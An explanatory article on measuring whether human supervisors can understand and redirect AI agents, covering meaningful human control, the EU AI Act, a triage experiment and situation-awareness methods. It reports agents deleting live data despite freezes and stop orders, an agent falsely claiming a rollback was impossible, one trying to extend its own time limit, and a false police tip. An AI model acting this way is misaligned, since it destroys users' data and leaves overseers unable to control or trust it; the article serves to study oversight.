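# Measuring whether human supervisors can understand and redirect AI agents

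## What does supervising an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with limited human input between steps. People now give agents work such as writing software, sorting files and analysing laboratory data. Many laws, company policies and safety plans rely on a human supervisor to notice when the agent goes wrong and correct or stop it, but the person assigned this role may not be able to do so in time. Researchers in aviation, process control and driving have long measured how well people supervise older kinds of automation, and a smaller body of experiments now measures how well they supervise AI agents.

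In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, with the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. By SaaStr's account, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin did not see it happen. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reproduces a post in which he wonders whether the agent deleted his data "between my last session and now".

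The agent then wrote that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible, but the rollback worked. Because Lemkin had relied on the agent for the answer, he believed for a time that he could not undo the deletion. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement. The much-repeated story that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty is also weak evidence about the cause, because the agent generated that explanation under questioning. The deletion itself is well established, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it and called it unacceptable.

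The better-documented cause is that Replit kept one database for both development and live customers, so an agent working on a draft could reach the real records. According to SaaStr, the platform also could not enforce a freeze. Lemkin's freeze consisted only of instructions in a chat window. He says the agent broke another freeze on July 20, seconds after he complained that nobody could enforce one. Replit responded by separating development and production data, and its documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app.

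### How an agent runs

Typed rules constrain an agent only weakly because of how the agent works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the language model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something such as a command or a search. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and control goes back to the user. Bolin counts the whole process as a single turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

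During a turn, the agent goes from request to finished work alone unless the harness pauses to ask permission or the person interrupts. Whatever the person typed beforehand is one passage in a long prompt. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, concludes that a typed prohibition works as one request among others, and the agent can still violate it. An instruction can also be lost, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, a step that engineers call compaction. A rule from an early message survives only if the condensed version includes it.

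### Understanding and redirection

Lemkin could neither see what the agent was doing nor dependably prevent it. Other supervisors have lacked only one of the two.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave her inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that handles email and other office chores. She told it to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her messages in bulk. Her screenshots, described by Krebs on Security (2026), show her ordering it by instant message to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, as Ahmed reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). By then, according to Wang and colleagues, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Ahmed's account suggests that compaction was the cause. Yue had first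 tried the agent on a small test inbox, but the real one was too large for it to keep following the same instruction.

Nick Davidov, a developer, had the opposite problem when he asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to tidy his wife's desktop. The agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files, dev.ua reports, and he gave it. Another command then erased a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. Davidov could refuse a deletion, and presumably halt the run, but he could not see which files were being deleted. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reports that he learned of the loss from the agent's message and recovered the pictures only because Apple's iCloud could restore an earlier backup.

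A supervisor understands an agent if they can tell what it is doing and whether it is wrong. They redirect it by giving an instruction that changes what it does next, including an instruction to stop or to undo its work. Yue understood the agent but could not redirect it, while Davidov had controls but didn't know anything that would have led him to use them. So a good score on one ability is not evidence of the other. Both are needed for meaningful human control, which requires that people have real influence over a system and can fairly answer for what it does.

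Product makers have tended to give users controls. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said users are "always in control" because they can approve consequential actions, interrupt the agent or take over. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, object that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They argue that a supervisor needs to know the system's abilities and limits, see its actions, control its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. Among the agents they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, sometimes provided control, and neglected the knowledge and visibility that both depend on.

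### Before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh's primer, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, including analyses of fruit-fly videos, and judge whether the work is scientifically acceptable. The fieldwork covers episodes from one expert team, so it can show how people checking an agent's work can miss a fault, but not how often this happens. The team also had an advantage over most supervisors because it wrote the tasks and knew roughly what the answers should be.

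Supervision can begin before the agent starts work, which Passi and Singh call steering. Steering includes configuration, which sets boundaries such as the folders an agent can open or the number of tool calls it can make, and guidance, which supplies a plan, background or a partial solution. A firm boundary can rule out a whole class of fault, as separate databases do, but only if someone has anticipated the fault and the agent cannot change the boundary. When Sakana AI, a software company, tested its research agent, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A boundary may also leave some tools uncovered. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere.

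The laboratory team argued about how much guidance to give the agent. A short prompt left the agent to choose its own method, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. A long prompt listed intermediate steps and file conventions, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the task. Writing out every step also requires someone to do a good part of the work before the agent starts. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but used more tokens, the units of text that determine cost, with the long one.

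An approval prompt lets a person allow or reject one proposed action before the agent carries it out. It works well for faults that are visible in the action itself, such as a command to delete a live database. It does little against a fault spread over several harmless-looking steps, and nothing against an action that doesn't trigger a prompt. Davidov had approved deleting temporary files, but the photographs were deleted in a different operation. Passi and Singh say people struggle to judge an interim step because they cannot easily reconstruct how the agent reached it. Reviewing every action also gives up most of the benefit of delegating.

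Watching live means following the agent's plan, tool calls and interim results as they appear. The hard part is knowing where to look. In one task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as stance, with the leg on the ground, or swing, with the leg in the air. To check its work, a researcher the primer calls Ryo plots the positions of the left and right front legs against time. The two legs alternate in a walking fly, so if the lines rise and fall together, Ryo can see at a glance that something earlier went wrong. But the plot still looks plausible if the labels are off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. Without a correction, the agent can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the code will still run without errors.

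The episode is better evidence of what a watcher needs than of how well watching works, because Ryo was checking an analysis and the team did not watch its agents continuously. Agents can also act too quickly for a watcher to intervene. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards removes the time pressure, and in the laboratory it exposed the fault that is hardest to spot from results. The task was to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. The agent used a single fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the permitted error and the run passed. The researchers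 found the fault only when they went through the agent's steps.

Such a review depends on the trace, the record of an agent's steps, outputs and stated reasons, and traces get long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five agents that make up the Magentic-One system exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking the agent for a summary instead is unreliable, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, as Lemkin's rollback showed. Review can also come very late. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later,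 on October 7, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

### Situation awareness and the outcomes of a check

Researchers who study how people work with machines call the understanding a supervisor needs "situation awareness" and divide it into three levels. Perception is noticing what is happening, for example that messages are disappearing from an inbox. Comprehension is understanding what that means, in this case that the agent has stopped asking for confirmation. Projection is anticipating what will happen next, such as the inbox being empty within minutes, and it largely determines whether a person acts in time.

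A supervisor can reach the lower levels without the higher ones. Someone who looks at the fly plot with its labels one frame off sees the data clearly but draws the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a scrolling log of tool calls helps a supervisor perceive what the agent did but leaves them to work out the meaning and consequences.

In every form of supervision, a person who checks an action either accepts or rejects it, and the action is either sound or faulty, so there are four possible outcomes.

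| | The action is faulty | The action is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor rejects it | Catch | False alarm |
| The supervisor accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The catch rate is the number of catches divided by the number of faulty actions. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound actions. Neither rate is very informative alone. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 are faulty, a supervisor who approves everything is right 98% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. A supervisor who rejects everything catches all 20 faults but gets no work out of the agent. A more careful supervisor might have a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means catching 16 faults and rejecting 49 sound actions. Both rates look respectable, but about three quarters of that supervisor's rejections are mistakes.

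Someone has to decide what counts as a fault before any of this can be counted. The analysis that used one fly for the whole group was a correct acceptance if judged by its figures, but a miss if judged by the laboratory's rule, which is to compute a value for each fly and then average. A catch also records only that the person noticed and objected, and Yue lost the emails even though she did both.

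## How can "meaningful human control" be turned into something that can be tested?

Whether Yue had meaningful control over her agent depends on what the phrase requires, which the people who introduced it did not specify. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Critics feared that these weapons could not tell civilians from combatants. Some held that no machine should decide who lives, and many worried that courts would have nobody to hold responsible for a war crime. The campaign group Article 36 turned these concerns into the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

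The principle won wide support, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, so they could not derive rules or designs from it. Scholars disagreed, for instance, about whether a person must decide on each attack just before it happens, or whether it is enough for a commander to follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Being present is clearly not enough. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on causes what follows, but has neither the information nor the options to change it for the better.

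### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. They built on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. On this view, an autonomous system becomes part of the process through which people act.

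Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This means the system would have acted differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

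Yue's trial with a small inbox may have misled her in a similar way. The agent seemed to respond to her wish to be consulted, but if compaction caused the later deletions, its good behaviour depended on the conversation staying short. A test of tracking therefore has to vary the agent's circumstances. The tester can impose a freeze and lift it, lengthen the conversation, or swap a disposable file for an irreplaceable one, and record whether the agent's actions change when, and only when, they should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that any practical test will need a threshold of responsiveness, but they don't set one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, later tried to make the condition usable for cars that switch between human and automated driving.

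The relevant reasons don't have to be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even when the person inside would prefer to speed, and in that case it tracks the reasons of legislators. The reasons also don't have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is clearly guilty, yet meets both conditions.

The tracing condition requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its actions. That responsibility can come from a choice made well before the harm, as when a driver chooses to drink and is then in no state to drive safely. The same person must understand both things. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts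 responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition, even if everyone means well. The Replit deletion partly resembles this case. The company was in a position to know that drafts and live customers shared a database, but Lemkin had to answer to the people whose records were in it.

Tracing is harder to test than tracking. An examiner can ask a named person how the system behaves at its limits and compare the answers with the system's record. But the examiner can only ask whether that person accepts the blame that might follow, not verify it.

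### Which requirements can a tester observe?

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards. The first is an explicit boundary around the situations in which the system may operate, covering what it ought to do as well as what it can do. They call this a moral operational design domain, extending a term from automated driving. In their example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but that use falls outside its moral domain.

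The second property is that people and AI have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. If a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is driving. The third is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager may have the final say on hiring, for example, but has little real control if they sign whatever list the software produces. The fourth property is a two-way link between actions and decisions. People making a morally important decision know they will answer for its effects, and anyone looking at an effect can trace it to the decisions that led to it.

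Parts of this are easy to check. A tester can try to make an agent leave the folder it is supposed to stay in. An auditor can pick an outcome at random and see whether the logs lead back to a named person's decision. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundary to stay blurred, because people disagree about it and nobody can quantify its elements. They describe checking it as a process of deliberation that doesn't produce a yes-or-no answer.

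Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what someone needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

- epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm
- causal power, or the means to make a real difference to the system or its effects
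- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Epistemic access is close to understanding an agent, and causal power is close to being able to redirect it. The stop messages Yue typed on her phone are an example of what they call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to influence the system.

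These conditions are easier to test than tracking and tracing, because each concerns a particular person in a particular job. One useful method is the seeded error, a fault that testers place in the system's work to see whether the supervisor finds it.

| Condition | What a tester can observe | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Answers to questions about the agent's current activity; how many seeded errors the person finds | Knowledge of kinds of fault that the test left out |
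| Causal power | Whether an instruction changes what the agent does, and how soon | Whether the same control works in conditions nobody tried |
| Self-control | Whether performance holds up late in a long, dull shift | Attention when the person does not expect a test |
| Fitting intentions | Whether the person still intervenes when doing so costs them something | The intention itself |

Intentions are the hardest to test, since a supervisor who normally approves everything can behave well during a short test. Incentives are easier to inspect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report after every override may let bad output stand if they doubt they can justify the override. They also describe a hiring manager who has to both guard against unfair rejections and invite only the strongest candidates.

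All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues call a supervisor effective when the supervisor meets the conditions well enough for the task, and they deliberately do not specify how well that is.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law contains similar requirements and leaves the same gap. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the near-final text that Sterz and colleagues analyse, the people assigned to this role must be able to:

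- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must also give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

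Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven. The stop button is concrete, while understanding a system's limits is vague. The text names one psychological bias but omits others, as well as exhaustion and low motivation. It mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. The bigger omission for testing supervision is that none of the five items comes with a measurement. A provider could install a stop button and run a training course without anyone finding out what share of faults the overseer catches, how long the system takes to halt, or whether an overseer who is aware of over-reliance can resist it.

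Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in that part. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems covered by Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that writes software or tidies a desktop would probably fall outside both groups.

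Technical standards could eventually supply the missing measurements, because the Act presumes that a system meeting the official standards complies with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### Preventing harm and finding it afterwards

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes separating "control" from "oversight", since people often use one word for both. Control means operational measures that work before or while a system runs and aim to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and it often serves to find failures, repair them or deter future ones. For example, an auditor who reads a log on Friday cannot stop a deletion that happened on Tuesday. Oversight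 can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control. An anomaly detector can alert a person, but that person still needs a working way to intervene.

The distinction between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood imagine an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector controls the output if the line and the inspector count as one system, but oversees the line and removes its bad products if they count as two. So anyone reporting how well a person supervises an AI agent has to say which actions the agent had already taken when the person saw them.

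Manheim and Homewood also argue that live supervision is sometimes impossible. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for a person to supervise. They think live supervision is also impossible when a language model edits code in a complex program, because even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Automated tests may still catch the fault. They offer no measurements, but their argument implies that people will miss most faults of this sort, which could be tested by planting errors in code and counting how many reviewers find. They add that a second reviewer can make up for an occasional lapse by the first, but does not help if neither knows enough to recognise the fault. The number of reviewers is therefore a poor guide to how many faults a company will catch.

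Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define "oversight" more broadly, as deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

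Human oversight can take three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises bad behaviour and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to override the system only when it is wrong, and to do so well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Under this standard, the damage done by needless interventions also counts. Gaube and colleagues include slower work as oversight too, such as a developer studying weeks of results and retraining the system, or a compliance officer ordering the retraining.

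Harm is the right thing to care about, but it is hard to use as a measure of human control. It requires an estimate of how much harm would have happened without the supervisor. Serious harms are also rare, so a month without one is weak evidence that the supervision works. And harm can fall because the developer has improved the agent, even if the supervisor contributes nothing. Isolating the supervisor's effect takes an experiment in which the researchers decide when things go wrong.

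### An experiment with pandemic triage

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO try to measure meaningful human control, which they divide into three components. Subjective control is how much control a person feels they have. Normative control is the ability to make a human–AI team follow rules from an outside authority, such as medical guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the person's own values.

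The experiment took place in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds for COVID-19 patients. Twenty-one people aged 19 to 47, none of them working or studying in medicine, each played a physician. In each round, they had to assign each of 16 fictitious patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment. They had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and new patients kept arriving.

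Each participant first did the job alone. They then worked with an AI agent in three team designs, in random order and with a new set of patients each time. In one design, the agent supplied statistics and advice, and the participant decided. In another, the participant divided the patients between themselves and the agent. In the third, the agent triaged everyone by itself. In the two designs where it made decisions, the agent followed the ethical guidelines and a model of the participant's values, built from a short questionnaire about whether a patient's age, gender, marital status or profession should matter.

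To measure subjective control, the researchers asked participants how much control they had felt, and how content they were with the decisions on four randomly chosen patients. For normative control, they calculated the share of decisions that an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience judged to comply with the guidelines. For moral control, they scored each decision +1 if it fitted the participant's stated values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated, and averaged the scores.

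Neither felt control nor contentment differed significantly among the four conditions. Participants generally reported being in control, although they rated the task as difficult, and some told the experimenter they worried about whether they had done the right thing. Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines, but compliance differed among conditions. It was highest when person and agent divided the patients, followed by the design in which the agent only advised. When the agent worked alone, compliance was lower than in either of these designs and not significantly different from that of people without help. More simulated patients also survived under the two designs that kept the person involved.

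The moral measure failed. Average scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.12, with no significant difference between conditions, and overall they were not significantly different from zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect the questionnaire was at fault because it asked about preferences in the abstract instead of putting people in situations where they had to choose.

They write in the abstract that participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or took only some of the patients. That conclusion rests mainly on guideline compliance. Participants liked the fully autonomous design less, found it less believable and felt less moral strain under it, but they did not report significantly less control. The ratings of control alone would therefore not have shown that the design made a difference.

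Van den Bosch and colleagues themselves call compliance a weak measure, because a team can follow the rules by coincidence, without deliberate control. A person in full control can also break the rules. For example, the guidelines assigned a severely ill but fairly fit patient to intensive care, but a participant who expected worse cases might sensibly have chosen a ward bed to keep the intensive care bed free. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left, so this choice would have counted as a violation. The researchers believe some participants reasoned this way but could not confirm it.

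Compliance is also a problematic measure for comparing the designs. When the agent triaged alone, the score described its algorithm, since the participant could no longer influence the decisions. When it gave advice, the score could rise simply because people followed good advice. None of the three measures recorded whether a participant noticed bad advice and overruled it, which is a supervisor's main job. The study tested 21 laypeople in a simulation, so its results cannot settle how hospitals should use AI. They are better evidence that how much control people feel they have can differ from how they behave, a difference researchers have since captured by separating perceived, behavioural and effective oversight.

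### Control as a chain of probabilities

A more direct measure would start with a fault and track what the supervisor does about it. The definition below is new, though it borrows from the works above.

Choose a class of faults, a supervisor and a time budget, which is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more. Control is the probability that, when such a fault occurs, the supervisor detects it, diagnoses it, gives the right instruction and sees that instruction take effect within the budget. Write D for detection, G for diagnosis, I for the right instruction and E for its taking effect in time. Then:

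**Control = P(D) × P(G given D) × P(I given D and G) × P(E given D, G and I)**

Each probability after the first is calculated only from the cases that got through the earlier steps, so the formula holds exactly even though the steps influence one another.

In an invented example, a supervisor notices 80% of faults of a certain kind and correctly diagnoses 80% of those. They then give the right instruction 90% of the time, and 90% of those instructions take effect in time to prevent harm. Control is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52. Out of 100 faults, the supervisor would notice 80, diagnose 64, respond correctly to about 58 and prevent harm in about 52. Nearly half the faults would still cause harm, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

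If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. Yue's last factor was close to zero, so a clearer display would not have helped her. A better stop button would not have helped Davidov, because his first factor was close to zero. This is the practical reason for reporting all four factors and not only the final figure.

All the steps have to fit within the time available before the harm occurs. Suppose an agent will do irreversible damage 60 seconds after the first sign of trouble. The supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice, 25 to work out what is happening and 10 to type an instruction, and the agent takes another 10 to halt. That makes 65 seconds, so the harm still happens even though every step succeeds. A person watching live would have had almost no chance of stopping the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. An approval prompt gives the supervisor more time because the agent waits for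 an answer. A backup also gives more time, but only for some kinds of harm. Lemkin's working rollback gave him hours to prevent permanent loss, but it was already too late to prevent an outage for customers.

The supervisor must at least diagnose the fault well enough to choose the right response. A person who halts the agent at the first odd sign may avert a disaster without knowing what was wrong. A tester should record that as harm prevented but not as a correct diagnosis. Testers should also report a false-alarm rate with this figure, as they should with a catch rate.

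The class of faults matters just as much. Suppose a supervisor's control is 0.9 for deletions of live data and 0.05 for labels that are one video frame off. If deletions make up nine tenths of the test, the average is about 0.82. If the two kinds are equally common, the average falls to about 0.48, even though the supervisor is no worse at handling either. A single average for "control of the agent" therefore mostly reflects the mix of faults the testers chose.

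Multiplying the four factors from separate experiments is also risky. The faults that supervisors notice unaided are probably more obvious, and easier to diagnose, than a random selection. An experiment that points out every fault before asking for a diagnosis therefore doesn't measure how well supervisors diagnose the faults they notice themselves. The safest method is to follow the same people through the whole sequence. How many faults they need to face, and how high the result should be, depends on the stakes and the precision required.

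### Responsibility and success rates

Some philosophers would object that a supervisor's responsibility can't be measured by how often they prevent faults. Suppose two supervisors each prevent 52 faults in 100, but one is doing their best with a confusing display, while the other has an excellent display and spends the shift looking at their phone. The second is more to blame, despite having the same score. The separate factors would show at which step each supervisor fails to prevent faults, perhaps the same one, but not why. Explaining that takes evidence about self-control and intentions, which the definition does not include.

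Moral reasons raise a different difficulty, because deciding what counts as a fault can itself be a moral choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept tracking as a condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about the values the system should follow. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that meaningful human control remains a relatively vague and contested concept in law. In the triage experiment, even a perfect catch rate could not have shown whether a younger patient should get the last bed. A tester can measure only how well a supervisor enforces an answer someone else chose, and should report who chose it.

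Both objections show that a high score does not prove meaningful control, but they do much less to discredit a low score as evidence against it. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the knowledge, power and self-control to do so. If attentive, well-motivated supervisors almost never stop a certain kind of fault in time, they evidently lack the knowledge or the power. An organisation cannot then fairly claim that they are in control, even if their job description gives them that role.

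A good score is less conclusive. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and felt a weaker causal link to the drone's crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. People can be wrong about their own responsibility, but these feelings suggest a case that the formula would miss, in which a supervisor reliably prevents harm but may have no real say, because the procedure allows only the correct response.

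A low score can also shift responsibility from the supervisor to the company that deploys the agent. If a company measures its supervisor's control at 0.52 and deploys the agent anyway, it knows that about half of these faults will get past the supervisor. By the reasoning of the tracing condition, the company's choice to deploy may then be the most important decision behind a missed fault.

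## How do researchers measure whether an operator knows what is going on?

To detect and diagnose a fault, a supervisor needs to know what the system is doing. Counting the faults that people catch measures this knowledge only indirectly, because people can catch a fault by luck, or understand the situation and still miss a fault by making a bad decision. Faults may also be too rare to count. Since the late 1980s, aviation researchers have therefore tried to measure this knowledge, which they call situation awareness, more directly, mostly by asking people questions. Some pause the task and hide the display before asking, some ask while the task is running, and others have people rate their own awareness afterwards.

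### Pausing the task and hiding the display

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Mica Endsley, the engineer who devised it, explained how to use it in Garland and Endsley's conference proceedings, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995).

Researchers begin by working out what the operator needs to know. They use expert interviews, questionnaires and a goal-directed task analysis, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement* by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues. The analysis starts from the operator's goals, identifies the decisions each goal involves, and lists the information each decision requires. An air traffic controller's main goal, for example, is to keep aircraft apart. One decision is whether to warn two pilots whose paths may cross. To decide, the controller needs to know where the aircraft are,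 whether the pilots are following earlier advice, and how close the aircraft will come if nobody acts. Researchers then turn these needs into questions at the three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | Example of a question for an air traffic controller |
|---|---|
| Perception | What is this aircraft's altitude? |
| Comprehension | Is this aircraft following the advice you gave it? |
| Projection | Which aircraft will come too close together if they stay on course? |

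During the test, the participant flies the simulated aircraft or directs the simulated traffic as usual. At an unpredictable moment, the simulation stops, the displays go blank and the questions appear. The participant answers from memory, guessing if unsure. After a couple of minutes, the simulation resumes where it left off.

Most of the correct answers come from the simulator's record at the moment of the freeze. An expert who can see all the information decides the answers that the record can't settle. A participant's answer counts as correct if it falls within an agreed tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour either side of an aircraft's true speed. Skipped questions count as wrong.

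The unpredictability matters because people adapt to the test. In an earlier study, participants worked out that the freezes coincided with particular events and could prepare for them. The choice of questions can also distort the results. A pilot who expects to be asked about fuel will watch the fuel gauge, and the apparent gain in awareness may just be attention taken from something else. Endsley therefore recommends drawing the questions at random from the whole list of things the operator needs to know. She also advises leaving the first three to five minutes undisturbed so that participants can form a picture of the situation. For each design tested, she recommends collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question.

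### An example from air traffic control

*Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control* (Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2000) used the method on air traffic controllers whose job had changed from controlling to supervising. The study for the US Federal Aviation Administration simulated a future in which pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers could warn pilots and suggest manoeuvres, but the pilots could ignore them. The researchers scripted the traffic so that most aircraft stayed safely apart, but in every scenario some would come too close unless the controller stepped in.

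The study compared two displays. One was the standard radar screen with paper flight strips, which carry each flight's details. The other added a small window listing aircraft that were turning, climbing, descending or changing speed, along with each one's target heading, altitude or speed. Ten experienced controllers worked through three scenarios with each display. Each scenario lasted about 45 minutes and froze four times, for 240 freezes in total.

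At each freeze, the controller saw a map showing only the sector's boundaries and navigation points, and marked where the aircraft were. The controller was then asked questions about those aircraft. An expert observer, who could still see the radar data and flight strips, supplied the answers that the computer could not. Each freeze lasted about five minutes, and the controller then had a few seconds to look at the screen before the traffic moved again.

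The clearest result came from asking controllers whether aircraft were following the advice they had received. Controllers answered correctly 6.1% of the time with the standard display and still only 18.8% of the time with the extra window. A general rating of awareness would not have shown the designers which information controllers lacked.

However, this was the only one of 19 freeze-probe scores that differed significantly between the displays. With 19 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference. The result is plausible because the window showed where each aircraft was heading, but the study needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

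### Asking while the task runs

Real-time probes avoid the freeze. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers one question at a time with the display still visible. Someone who can see the screen can usually find the answer, so researchers measure response time as well as accuracy. A person who is following the situation should reply faster, because they already know the answer or where to look. The operator can put off a question until a convenient moment, usually by waiting to signal "ready".

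There is some evidence that these response times measure something useful. Strybel cites work by SPAM's developer, Francis Durso, and his colleagues in which response times predicted novice controllers' performance even after accounting for differences in their cognitive skills.

Endsley and Sollenberger's team tried a similar method in the same scenarios. An experimenter posing as the controller of a neighbouring sector asked questions over the headset, such as which aircraft had to be handed over within three minutes. The controllers answered 95% of the questions correctly, so the researchers could learn very little from accuracy. Response times did not differ significantly between the two displays, and were unrelated to how accurately the controllers answered the same questions during the freezes.

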